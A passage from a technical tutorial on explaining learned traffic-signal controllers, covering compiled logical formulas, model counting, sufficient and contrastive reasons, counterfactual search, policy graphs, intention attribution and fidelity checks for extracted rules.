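This form is called *d-DNNF*, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. "Negation normal form" means that the formula uses only "and", "or" and "not", and that "not" stands directly in front of a variable. The other two words name the properties that make counting easy:

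- *Decomposability*: the parts joined by an "and" have no variables in common.
- *Determinism*: no two parts joined by an "or" can be true at the same time. This has nothing to do with whether the policy is deterministic.

Splitting on a variable produces determinism automatically, because one branch contains N and the other contains "not N".

### Counting and conditioning by hand

To count the solutions of a d-DNNF formula, replace every "and" with multiplication, every "or" with addition and every variable, with or without "not", with 1. The first branch of the toy formula gives

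1 × 1 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4

and the second gives

1 × (1 + 1) × [(1 × 1) + (1 × 1)] = 4

The total is 8, which is the number of different records.

The arithmetic fails without the two properties. "N and not N" isn't decomposable, because its parts share a variable. It has no solutions, but multiplication gives 1 × 1 = 1. "N or L" isn't deterministic, because both parts can be true at once. It has three solutions among the four combinations of N and L, but addition gives 2 + 2 = 4 because it counts the combination with both true two times.

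Counting also requires *smoothness*, which means that all the parts of an "or" mention the same variables. The formula "N or (not N and L)" is deterministic and has the same three solutions, but the arithmetic gives 1 + 1 = 2. The first part doesn't mention L, so it is counted as one solution even though L can take either value there. Adding "and (L or not L)" to the first part fixes this. That is why the toy formula contains apparently useless pieces such as "(E or not E)".

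*Conditioning* means fixing the value of a variable. To find what happens when a left-turning car is waiting, the program replaces L with true and "not L" with false, which count as 1 and 0. The first branch now gives 1 × 1 × 2 × (1 + 0) = 2 and the second gives 1 × 2 × [(1 × 1) + (0 × 1)] = 2, so four solutions remain, two of which have the phase EWL.

The program reports the ratio of two counts as a likelihood:

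likelihood of x = (number of solutions in which x is true) / (number of all solutions)

If a left-turning car is waiting, the likelihood of EWL is therefore 2/4, or 50 per cent. The same procedure can also be used in reverse, to find which cars are likely to be waiting given the signal. Conditioning on NS leaves four solutions. N is true in all four and L is true in two, so the likelihood is 100 per cent for a north–south car and 50 per cent for a left-turning car.

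Compiling can take a long time but happens only once. After that, the time for each query grows at most polynomially with the size of the formula. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues give no compiling times or formula sizes for their controllers, so it is hard to judge how much time the method saves. An engineer could get the same likelihoods from a spreadsheet by deleting the duplicate rows, keeping the rows that meet the condition, and counting the phases. With 54,000 rows, a computer can do that almost instantly. Compilation is more useful when the list of rows would be too long to store, or when the engineer wants to examine the structure of the formula.

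How readable the structure is depends on which states occur in the records. Suppose the toy records lack the state N = 1, E = 1, L = 1. The first branch then becomes

N and NS and [(E and not L) or (not E and (L or not L))]

although the policy hasn't changed. E and L now appear in a complicated condition, but it describes the traffic and has no bearing on what the controller does. Records from a real junction have far more gaps than this. Agent 7 has at most 54,000 records for 72 million billion possible states, so much of its formula must describe which combinations of cars happened to turn up. A decision tree would leave such conditions out, because it needs to describe only the choice of phase.

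### What the queries returned

The three reported queries are about the choice of phase. The table shows the likelihood of each phase, given the facts in the second column.

| Controller | Known facts | NS | NSL | EW | EWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Car in the nearest east-straight cell; nearest east-left cell unknown; all other cells empty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Agent 7 | None | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
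| Agent 7 | Car in the nearest east-straight cell | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

With no facts given, the two phases for straight traffic have a combined likelihood of 70.9 per cent and the two for left turns 29.1 per cent. The researchers expected this because the simulated traffic contained more cars going straight. A car in the nearest east-straight cell raises the likelihood of EW from 37.3 to 58.2 per cent, which they also expected. The four likelihoods for this second query add up to 99.3 per cent, too far from 100 to be a rounding error, so at least one is probably slightly wrong.

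Agent 1's formula can also be queried for what the junction looks like when the agent chooses NS. Cars are then very likely in the north and south cells for straight traffic and less likely in the others. The user enters such queries in an interactive tool by switching variables on or off, and the tool draws the conditioned formula as a diagram. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) reported an earlier user study on how well people understand compiled logical explanations.

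Every answer matched the researchers' intuition, which they take as a good sign for debugging. This is fairly weak evidence, because a controller that gives green to roads with cars on them would produce answers like these even if it had serious faults elsewhere. A harder test would be to plant a fault in the controller, such as making it ignore a detector, and see whether an engineer could find it with the tool.

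The rise from 37.3 to 58.2 per cent is also hard to interpret because the 37.3 per cent covers all states, including those with a car in the first cell. The researchers describe the query as a way to learn the "marginal gain" in EW from seeing a car there. If half of the states have one, the likelihood of EW in the other half must be 16.4 per cent, because the average of 58.2 and 16.4 is 37.3. The difference between having a car in that cell and not having one would then be twice the rise in the table. The study doesn't give the share of states with a car there, so the true difference is unknown.

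Even the correct contrast wouldn't show that the car causes the choice. The toy policy ignores E, so it would make the same choices if that detector broke. But suppose the records never contain a north–south car and a straight east–west car at the same time. EW gets green in two of the six remaining states, or 33 per cent. Among the two states with E = 1, it gets green in one, or 50 per cent. EW is more likely when E = 1 because the north–south road is then always empty, and the controller does respond to that.

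At the simulated junction, a car in the first cell often has more cars behind it, and Agent 7 observes those too. The 58.2 per cent therefore also reflects whatever else tends to be true when that cell is occupied. To isolate the effect of the first cell, the engineer would have to change only that bit and feed the new state to the network.

### Counting states and counting visits

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues write that, under the conditions in the Agent 1 query, the controller will choose EW or EWL "with 50% chance". But they also assume that the policy is deterministic, so the 50% can't mean that the controller chooses at random.

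Agent 1 has eight bits, and the query fixes seven of them, which leaves two possible states, one with a car in the nearest east-left cell and one without. If the controller always chooses EW in one state and EWL in the other, each phase has one solution out of two, so its likelihood is 50 per cent. Presumably EWL gets green when a left-turning car is there. The engineer could check this by fixing the last bit as well, which would give one phase a likelihood of 100 per cent. Whenever a query leaves a single bit open, a deterministic policy can produce only likelihoods of 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

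This happens because "A or A" means the same as "A" in a logical formula, so a record that occurs a thousand times adds no more than a record that occurs once. The published method has no step that includes the number of repetitions in the counts. The likelihood of a phase is therefore its share of the *distinct* recorded states that fit the query, which can differ greatly from how often the controller chooses it.

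Suppose the north–south road at the toy junction is quiet, and the engineer has 100 records:

| N | E | L | Phase | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | EW | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | EWL | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | EW | 27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | EWL | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | NS | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | NS | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | NS | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | NS | 2 |

The controller chose NS in 20 of the 100 decisions, but NS accounts for four of the eight states, so the formula gives it a likelihood of 50 per cent.

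| Phase | Share of distinct states | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| NS | 50% | 20% |
| EW | 25% | 67% |
| EWL | 25% | 13% |

Straight east–west traffic gets about five times as much green time as left turns, even though the two have the same figure in the middle column. That column therefore does not show shares of green time. If the north–south road became so busy that the controller chose NS in 80 per cent of decisions, the middle column would stay the same as long as every state still occurred at least once.

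A query similar to the Agent 1 query sets N = 0 and E = 1 and leaves L unknown. Two states fit, so the formula gives EW and EWL 50 per cent each, but in the records EW has 27 of the 32 decisions, or 84 per cent. Reverse queries have the same problem. A left-turning car is waiting in half of the NS states but in only a quarter of the NS decisions.

The published figure of 50.0 per cent supports this reading. A share of decisions would come to 50.0 per cent only if the two states occurred almost equally often, which is unlikely, especially since fewer of the simulated cars turned left.

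The gap between counting states and counting decisions probably varies a lot from one controller to another. Agent 1 has only 256 possible states and at least 38,500 records, so each state occurs at least 150 times on average, and some must occur far more often than others. The formula discards these differences in frequency. Agent 7 can distinguish so many states that most of its records in heavy traffic may be unique. If so, the two counts are nearly the same there, and a likelihood of 37.3 per cent for EW may be close to how often the controller chose it. The counts still differ in quiet periods, because an empty junction counts as one state however long it stays empty.

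The likelihoods also depend on how long the engineer records. Suppose a short recording at the toy junction contains all four states with N = 0 but only one with N = 1. NS then has a likelihood of one in five, or 20 per cent. A longer recording adds the three missing states and raises it to 50 per cent, although neither the policy nor the traffic has changed. Because the likelihood is a share of distinct states, it can keep drifting as rare states turn up, whereas a share of decisions would normally settle as the recording got longer.

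Counting states is still useful for finding rare but dangerous decisions. A decision that occurs once in 54,000 records barely changes a share of decisions, but it has the same weight as any other in a count of states. Someone looking for odd behaviour may want to know that the controller chose NSL in 40 different situations with no car in the north-left or south-left cells, even if all of them were rare. The tool would only need to label its output as a number of recorded situations instead of a likelihood.

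To answer questions about how often something happens, the engineer needs to keep the number of repetitions. *Policy graphs* do this by estimating the probability of each action in a discretised state from how often the agent took it there, as Montese describes in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. The intention-aware graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are built on the same kind of model. If the state description at the toy junction included only N and E, a policy graph would give EW a probability of 84 per cent at N = 0 and E = 1. This is the correct frequency with which EW follows such a state, but the controller does not choose at random, because the missing variable L determines the phase every time.

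Logic programs can also take frequency into account through *weighted model counting*, which replaces the 1 for each variable with a weight. In the 100 records, N is 1 in 20 per cent of decisions and L in 18 per cent. Giving N a weight of 0.2, "not N" 0.8, L 0.18 and "not L" 0.82, with the two values of E also adding up to 1, the formula gives

- NS: 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 20 per cent
- EWL: 0.8 × 0.18 = 14.4 per cent
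- EW: 0.8 × 0.82 = 65.6 per cent

These are close to the true shares of 20, 13 and 67 per cent, but not exact, because the calculation treats N and L as independent and they are slightly related in the records. On a real road, a car in one cell often has another car right behind it, so the error could be much larger. Attaching a weight to each whole record would make the shares exact, but the compiler could then merge fewer records and the formula would be larger.

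### Random policies, thresholds and unrecorded states

The method of Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues doesn't cover policies that choose partly at random, and they name weighted model counting as the way to handle these. Suppose the controller at the toy junction explores now and then, and in the state N = 1, E = 0, L = 0 it chooses NS eight times and EW once. Both records become solutions of the formula, so the single random choice counts as much as the eight deliberate ones, and each phase has a likelihood of 50 per cent in that state. An engineer should therefore switch off exploration before recording and check the records for states that appear with more than one phase.

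Such states can also appear when the log omits an input the controller uses. If a controller uses the time of day but the log contains only detector bits, the same bits may lead to NS in the morning and EW at night. The records then look random even though the policy is deterministic.

The other stated limit is that the method handles only discrete states and actions. Removing this limit would require finding the state and action thresholds that make the controller easiest to interpret, but the researchers don't propose a measure of interpretability that a program could optimise. Terra and colleagues later used small trees to place thresholds, but theirs is an easier problem because the trees only have to separate the recorded actions.

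Coarser thresholds can also put states in which the controller keeps the phase in the same region as states in which it switches. The discretised records then contain both actions for the same bits, and the formula treats the two actions as equally likely, even if one is a hundred times as common. Hayes and Shah's method has the same weakness.

The formula reproduces every record exactly, so its fidelity on the records of a deterministic policy is 100 per cent. That figure means little, because a plain list of the records would achieve it too. Predicting the phase in an unrecorded state is harder, and the formula can't do it. Fixing the bits of such a state leaves no solutions, so the likelihood becomes 0/0.

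Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues illustrate compilation with a small driving example whose records cover three of four possible combinations. If the key is in the car and drive mode is on, the agent drives. If the key is in but drive mode is off, it switches drive mode on. If the key is out and drive mode is off, it inserts the key. The records don't include the key being out with drive mode on, so the compiled formula treats that combination as impossible. In a car, it may nearly be. But at a junction with 80 detector bits, nearly every combination is missing from the records, and many of the missing ones could still occur.

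Queries that fix only a few bits avoid the 0/0 problem, because thousands of recorded states usually match them. Fixing more bits leaves fewer matching records. For example, an investigator might enter all 80 bits from the moment before an accident and find that the formula has no matching solution. A decision tree fitted to the same records would give a phase for that state, though possibly the wrong one.

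## What the rules can answer: when, why, why not and what next

After an accident, an investigator may want to know which facts about the traffic determined the phase, and what would have changed it. The likelihoods from a compiled formula don't answer this well, because they usually describe many states at once. Most of the better answers require only the rules or the network, but explaining what happens next also requires records of how one state followed another.

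### When does the controller choose a phase?

The rules for the toy junction show when the policy takes an action. For example, left turns get green when N = 0 and L = 1. Autonomous Policy Explanation produces the same kind of description by simplifying the list of recorded states.

*On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) considers the question one variable at a time. A fact is *mandatory* for an action if it is true in every state where the controller chooses that action, and *forbidden* if it is true in none of them. A variable is *irrelevant* if changing it never affects whether the controller chooses the action. For EWL, L = 1 is mandatory, N = 1 is forbidden and E is irrelevant.

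A fact can be mandatory for an action without being sufficient for it. At the toy junction, left turns get green only when a left-turning car is waiting (L is 1), but the controller chooses NS in two of the four states where L is 1.

Checking for mandatory and forbidden facts is quick with a d-DNNF formula. To test whether L = 1 is mandatory for EWL, a program fixes EWL and L = 0 and looks for a solution. It finds none, so L = 1 is mandatory. Irrelevance is harder to check, and the fast method that Audemard and colleagues give for it needs a more restricted kind of formula. They show that for logical circuits in general, every question they study is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is a good reason to compile a controller, or fit a tree to it, before asking these questions.

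### Why this phase in this state?

In the state N = 1, E = 1, L = 0, the controller chooses NS. The state contains three facts, but N = 1 is enough to explain the choice, because all four states with N = 1 get the same phase. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of facts about a state that fixes the action whatever the other variables are. In symbols, a set X of variables is sufficient in state v if

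for every state x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(x) = π(v)

where π is the policy. The set is minimal if this fails as soon as any variable leaves X. The facts E = 1 and L = 0 are not a sufficient reason for NS, because the controller chooses EW when N is 0. In the state N = 0, E = 1, L = 1, the sufficient reason for EWL has two facts, N = 0 and L = 1.

Much of the literature calls such a set an abductive explanation or a prime implicant explanation. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses the same definition for variables with any finite number of values, so the definition also covers a queue that can be low, medium or high. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) uses the idea to measure readability. A yes-or-no function is interpretable at level k if every input has a sufficient reason with at most k facts. By the same standard, the toy policy is interpretable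 at level 2.

A path through a decision tree always contains a sufficient reason, but it may contain other facts too. For N = 1, E = 1, L = 0, the tree that tests E first follows the path "E = 1 and N = 1", although N = 1 alone is enough. For N = 0, E = 1, L = 1, the same tree uses three tests, although two facts are enough. The tree that tests N first has no unnecessary tests on any path.

Choosing a better tree doesn't always solve this problem. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that even the smallest tree for a policy can have paths with arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. Suppose a crossing has ten push buttons and pedestrians get green if any of them has been pressed. The smallest tree checks the buttons one after another. If only the last button has been pressed, the path contains nine "not pressed" conditions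 and one "pressed", although the last condition is enough. If the third and seventh buttons have both been pressed, either is a sufficient reason, but the path includes only the one the tree checks first.

Izza and colleagues found unnecessary conditions in published trees, in trees built by several learning programs and even in provably optimal trees. One published tree predicts whether someone will read a message. Its path for a short follow-up message by a known author has three conditions, but "short" and "known author" are enough to predict that the person will read it, because the tree makes the same prediction for every short message that starts a new thread.

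Surplus conditions are easy to remove. A program drops one condition from the path and checks whether the rest still rule out every leaf with a different action. In the tree that tests E first, every leaf for EW or EWL requires N = 0, so N = 1 rules them all out and the program can drop E = 1. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) shows how to detect whether a path has any surplus condition in time proportional to the size of the tree.

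Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, apply a similar procedure to compiled formulas. For N = 1, E = 1, L = 0 at the toy junction, it works as follows:

1. Start with all three facts.
2. Drop N = 1. The remaining facts fit one state with NS and one with EW, so put N = 1 back.
3. Drop E = 1. Both states with N = 1 and L = 0 have the phase NS, so leave E out.
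4. Drop L = 0. All four states with N = 1 have the phase NS, so leave L out too.

With 80 detector bits, this takes 80 tests. In each test, the program fixes the facts it has kept, excludes the phase it is trying to explain and looks for a solution. Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time for d-DNNF and for several more restricted forms, including ordered binary decision diagrams. A year earlier, Audemard and colleagues had given stricter conditions, which d-DNNF in general did not meet. The procedure finds a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but running the tests in a different order might produce a shorter one. Finding the shortest reason can be much harder.

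Finding one reason takes polynomial time for some other models. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers among them, and notes practical limits for neural networks. In a monotonic classifier, raising an input can only push the output in one direction, so the test is simple. A program sets all the dropped inputs to their lowest values, then to their highest, and checks whether the two predictions agree, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates.

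These guarantees hold only for the states that the formula covers, so a reported reason can be wrong when the formula comes from records that omit some states. Suppose the toy records contain no state with both N = 1 and E = 1. In the state N = 0, E = 1, L = 0, the procedure first drops N, because every recorded state with E = 1 and L = 0 has the phase EW. It then keeps E and L and reports "a car is waiting to go straight east or west, and none is waiting to turn left". But the controller ignores E and would choose NS if a north–south car arrived. The true reason is N = 0 and L = 0. An engineer who has the network can catch such errors by testing it on unrecorded states that fit the reported reason.

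### Why not another phase?

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of variables that could change the action if their values changed and all others stayed the same. The state N = 0, E = 1, L = 1 has two contrastive explanations, N alone and L alone. Every sufficient reason must share at least one variable with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the action could change while all the facts in the reason stayed true. Here the only sufficient reason contains both N and L. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) proves that a program can compute all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time.

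"Why not another phase?" can mean any other phase or a particular one. In the state N = 1, E = 1, L = 0, removing the north–south car is enough to change the phase to EW. To explain why left turns didn't get green, the nearest state in which they do is N = 0, E = 1, L = 1, which requires two changes. Both changed states are *counterfactuals*.

STACHE, which Elashkin and Grumberg published in December 2025, looks for counterfactuals by querying the policy itself. This avoids errors from extracted rules, and the method doesn't need to see inside the network. It does need a factored state and a measure of distance:

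distance(s, s′) = sum of |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over numerical variables + number of categorical variables that differ

Moving a taxi two cells therefore counts as 2, while changing a passenger's location from any landmark to any other counts as 1.

The program uses breadth-first search, which checks states in order of their distance from the starting state. If a state has the same action as the starting state, the program adds it to the *robustness region* and puts its neighbours in the queue. If the action differs, the program records it as a counterfactual and doesn't search beyond it. The robustness region therefore contains all the states reachable from the start by single steps without the action changing.

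At the toy junction, a search from N = 0, E = 1, L = 1 records the changes to N and L as counterfactuals and adds only the state with E changed to the region. That state's other two neighbours each have a different phase from it, so the search ends with a region of two states.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid collects a passenger at one landmark and delivers them to another. A state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, so there are 500 possible states. They compared deep Q-networks from three stages of training. The table shows the action each network chose and the size of its robustness region.

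| Situation | Untrained | Half-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is beside the passenger | north, 9 states | pick up, 3 states | pick up, 3 states |
| Taxi must drive to the passenger | – | north, 1 state | south, 125 states |

In the first situation, driving north meant hitting a wall. After training, the three states in the region differed only in the destination, which is irrelevant to picking someone up. The fourth possible destination is presumably the landmark where the passenger already is. Moving the taxi one row or putting the passenger somewhere else made the network drive instead of picking the passenger up. In the second situation, the fully trained network kept driving south in a quarter of all 500 states.

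Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that require precision and grow for navigation. The two examples fit this pattern but cover only two starting states. The examples also show that a region's size does not measure the quality of the move, since nine states surrounded a useless move and only three surrounded a correct one.

The same caution applies to their results on MiniGrid, where an agent must cross an empty room. The agent chose to move forward from two different positions, but the region had 16 states in the first case and only two in the second. They call the second decision brittle and take it as a sign that the policy lacks confidence there. A small region may instead mean that the agent is near a place where it should turn, and an engineer would have to check the neighbouring actions to find out.

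The search also ignores whether a state can occur. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 combinations are unreachable, so a region or a counterfactual may include situations the controller will never face. The choice of variables affects which counterfactual is nearest. If the state records only whether a north–south car is waiting, clearing that road counts as one step. If it records the number of cars, clearing a queue of six takes six steps, and a change to another road may become the nearest counterfactual.

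Large regions take a lot of computation to explore. If 20 of the 80 detector bits have no effect on a decision, the region contains at least 2²⁰ states, or about a million. STACHE has a shorter version that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. This version doesn't map the full region, but it is enough for an engineer who only wants to know what would have changed the phase.

### What happens next?

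The rules give the phase for any state but don't predict the next state, which depends on arriving traffic. To predict a sequence of phases, a program needs records of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the action taken in it and the next state.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise such records as an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another. Their program builds the graph in four steps:

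1. Discard any transition in which the current policy would have chosen a different action, and group the remaining states by action.
2. For each yes-or-no variable in each group, calculate how strongly it is related to the state's value, or expected return.
3. Split a group on its most important variable, and repeat until no variable's importance exceeds a threshold.
4. For each pair of groups, calculate the share of transitions from the first that lead to the second.

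The importance of a variable is the difference between the average value of the states where it is 0 and the average value of the states where it is 1, multiplied by √(p₀p₁). Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states where the variable is 0 and 1. Suppose the EW states have an average value of −10 when E = 0 and −14 when E = 1, and E is 0 in half of them. The importance of E is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the threshold is 1, the program splits the group on E.

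This split helps predict delay, but E has no effect on the phase. Because the groups depend on value as well as action, changing one of the variables that define a state's group does not always change how the agent treats that state, contrary to what Topin and Veloso write. TripleTree's regions similarly mix value and action. An engineer who wants to know which facts decided the phase needs a sufficient reason instead.

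For a simple example of the probabilities, take the 100 records from the toy junction with a quiet north–south road and use one group per phase. Suppose the decisions followed each other like this:

| Current phase | Next is NS | Next is EW | Next is EWL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| EW | 14 | 46 | 7 | 67 |
| EWL | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |

After NS, the probability that left turns get green at the next decision is 4/20, or 20 per cent. For the decision after that, we add the probabilities of the three possible routes: 0.20 × 4/20 + 0.60 × 7/67 + 0.20 × 2/13, or about 13 per cent.

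The calculation for two decisions relies on the *Markov assumption*, which here means that the next group depends only on the current one. That is doubtful in this example. A left-turning car was waiting in 5 of the 20 NS records. If EWL came next in three of those five and in only one of the other 15, its probability would be 60 per cent with a left-turning car waiting and 7 per cent without one. The overall figure of 20 per cent would fit neither case. Splitting the NS group on L would correct this.

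Topin and Veloso tested their method on a task they invented, in which an agent makes an item that requires other items first. With 15 yes-or-no variables, the task had 32,768 states. Given transitions from 10 per cent of the states, the graph correctly classified variables as important or unimportant more than 93 per cent of the time, and with 80 per cent of the states it reached 98.7 per cent. It consistently predicted the agent's later actions when the outcomes of actions were certain, but its accuracy fell gradually with the number of steps when outcomes involved chance. The number of groups grew far more slowly than the number of states, in tests with up to about a billion states.

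These results are good, but the problem was favourable. The task has a clear structure of prerequisites that the graph can capture, and the values came from an exact planning method instead of a neural network's estimates. There were also no tests with people.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states that the policy is likely to move between, regardless of which actions it takes. Within each group, the method picks out "strategic states" that lie on many of the likely paths to other groups. For an agent that has to cross four connected rooms, the groups were roughly the rooms and the strategic states were the doorways. In large problems, the method considers only states within a set number of moves from the current one.

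Luss and colleagues describe strategic states as intermediate goals and report that they helped people understand the policy in a user study. "Head for the door on the right" is easier to follow than a list of directions for every square. But any agent that leaves a room has to pass through a doorway, so finding many paths through one is weak evidence that the agent is aiming for it.

### Attributing aims with policy graphs

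Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues address the agent's aims more directly by letting a person propose them. They start from a policy graph whose regions are defined by predicates that people choose. For each region s, the program estimates P(s′, a | s), the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a and then arrived in region s′.

The person then proposes a *desire*, which is a set of states and an action to take in them. At the toy junction, one desire could be to serve left-turning cars, which means choosing EWL when L = 1. The *intention value* of a state is the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil the desire from there. If this value reaches a chosen *commitment threshold*, such as 0.5, the program attributes to the agent the intention to fulfil the desire. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

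For example, suppose the controller has just chosen NS while a left-turning car is waiting, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the north–south road will be clear at the next decision. If it is clear, the controller serves the left-turning car; otherwise it chooses NS again, with the same chance the next time. The probability of serving the car is 60 per cent within one decision, 84 per cent within two and about 94 per cent within three. Over an unlimited time it is 100 per cent. By this definition, the controller intends to serve left turns even while it repeatedly makes them wait. The program ignores contributions below a cut-off, usually 0.0001, so the total may omit long chains of unlikely events.

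The graph can answer three kinds of question. Asked what the agent intends, the program lists the desires whose values exceed the threshold. Asked how the agent will fulfil one, it follows the most promising transitions or samples several possible futures. Asked why the agent took an action, it calculates how much that action is expected to raise the intention value:

expected increase = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × I(s′) − I(s)

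where I is the intention value. If the expected increase is negative, the action may still be a gamble, so the program also reports the chance that the value will rise.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare onion soup together. They proposed three desires: to start filling a pot, to add an onion to a partly filled pot and to deliver soup. They built the graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributed an intention to the best-case agent 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent chance of fulfilment. For agents that specialised in delivering soup in a small kitchen, it found an intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they seemed to be idle for most of the game.

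The periods without a clear intention helped reveal problems. In one game, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps because both pots were full and its partner wasn't passing it a plate. Later, it stood next to the delivery point with soup in its hands but kept trying to deal with an onion on the counter. In another kitchen, a trained agent never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the three desires. Its partner did all the work and still scored points, so the failure didn't show in the team's return.

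### Conditions and purposes

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "why". The first is about what led to an action, as in "the robot moved north because it was south of the delivery area and was holding the part". The second is about what the action was for, as in "I am boiling water to make spaghetti". Extracted rules explain actions only in the first sense. For example, "If N = 1, give NS green" states the condition for an action but doesn't show which of many possible purposes the action serves.

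The designers may have rewarded the controller for reducing everyone's delay but trained it where the north–south road was always busier. They may have left the east–west cars out of the reward by mistake. Or the reward may have been sensible and the training too short. All three causes could produce the same eight decisions, and so the same rules, but each needs a different fix. The engineer has to examine the reward and the training traffic to tell them apart.

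An intention value can't show whether an agent has a purpose either, because it measures how likely an outcome is. When Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied their method to an agent that moved at random, with no purpose, the method still attributed intentions to it in a few rare states, where random moves usually ended up fulfilling a desire.

The rules also don't show what an action causes. Transition records show what followed NS in states where the controller chose it, but the toy controller never chooses EW when N = 1, so the records contain nothing about what EW would have done there. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that questions about actions not taken require a causal model as well as statistics. STACHE's counterfactuals don't answer these questions, because they show what the controller would do if the traffic were different. To find out whether EW would have reduced the delay,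 an engineer has to start a simulator from the same state, force the lights to EW and see what happens to the queues.

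## Checking that the rules are faithful, work and can be read

Answers drawn from extracted rules are only as good as the rules, so an engineer should check the rules before relying on them.

| Check | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fidelity on new records | Agreement with the network in states left out of the fitting |
| Fidelity by action and in rare states | The same agreement, calculated separately for each phase and each unusual situation |
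| Coverage | The share of states with a matching rule, and the number of records behind each rule |
| Return | The total reward when the rules control the lights |
| Stability | Agreement between the results of repeated extractions |
| Readability | How well people can predict decisions or find faults with the rules in front of them |

Fidelity matters most if the network stays in charge, and return matters most if the rules will replace it.

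### Fidelity on new records

Before fitting, the engineer should set aside some records, preferably whole simulated runs, for testing only. Two decisions ten seconds apart often involve almost the same queues, so splitting them between the fitting and test sets makes the test too easy.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to neural networks that steer a team of drones. They used 100,000 records for fitting and another 20,000 for testing. Trees based on the raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2 per cent of the test records. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9 per cent. Low agreement on new records can therefore come from a poor state description, which limits fidelity, as well as from poor fitting.

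The fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If a network gives NS green in 90 per cent of records, the rule "always NS" has a fidelity of 90 per cent, and a rule set with 95 per cent fidelity removes only half of that rule's errors. In *ReShap*, one network chose a single action in all 173,506 recorded states of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and another chose a single action in all 278,159 recorded states of Road Runner. A tree with one leaf matched each network perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative.

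The test states should suit the purpose of the rules. If the rules are meant to explain a network that stays in use, the engineer needs states that the network reaches. If the rules are meant to replace the network, the engineer also needs states that the rules reach, which DAgger's loop can supply.

### Rare decisions that cost a lot

Suppose the engineer tests two rule sets on 1,000 new records from a junction where left turns are rare. Rule set A never gives left turns a green light. Rule set B gives them green whenever the network does, but sometimes confuses the other two phases.

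| Network's phase | Records | A agrees | B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| EW | 450 | 450 | 410 |
| EWL | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 910 (91%) |

A has the higher overall fidelity even though it misses every left turn. The average of the three separate fidelities is a better measure, since it is 67 per cent for A and 94 per cent for B.

A and B differ even more in how much expected return they lose. Suppose the Q-values in the left-turn records are those from the VIPER example with the blocked through lane, −12 for EWL and −40 for EW, and A chooses EW. Each of A's errors then lowers expected return by 28 points, and all 50 lower it by 1,400. If confusing NS with EW loses 1 point each time, B's 90 errors lose 90 points. These totals are rough because the states come from the network's runs, and A would soon reach worse ones.

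Separate figures for each phase can still hide errors in a rare situation. If the rules are wrong in ten NS records where the queue reaches back to the previous junction, and right in the other 490, fidelity for NS is 98 per cent. The engineer should list such situations in advance and test each one separately. If the records contain too few examples, the engineer can construct more and feed them to the network. Full agreement on a small sample is weak evidence, because rules that are wrong 14 per cent of the time in some situation still have a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 independent tests.

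Knowing where the disagreements occur also helps, but only alongside the number of decisions made there. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 per cent of their trees' disagreements with the networks happened in crowded areas and only 7 per cent happened close to another drone, where a collision was possible. They use this to explain why the trees and the networks had such similar collision rates. But the trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1 per cent of all decisions, so disagreements close to another drone make up about 0.15 per cent of the total. If a tenth of all decisions are made that close to another drone, the trees disagree with the networks in about 1.5 per cent of them, but if only a hundredth are, the rate would be an alarming 15 per cent or so.

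### Coverage

Some rule sets have no matching rule for certain states. If the rules cover 80 per cent of states and agree with the network in 98 per cent of those, they reproduce the network's choice in only 78.4 per cent of all states. The engineer should report all three figures.

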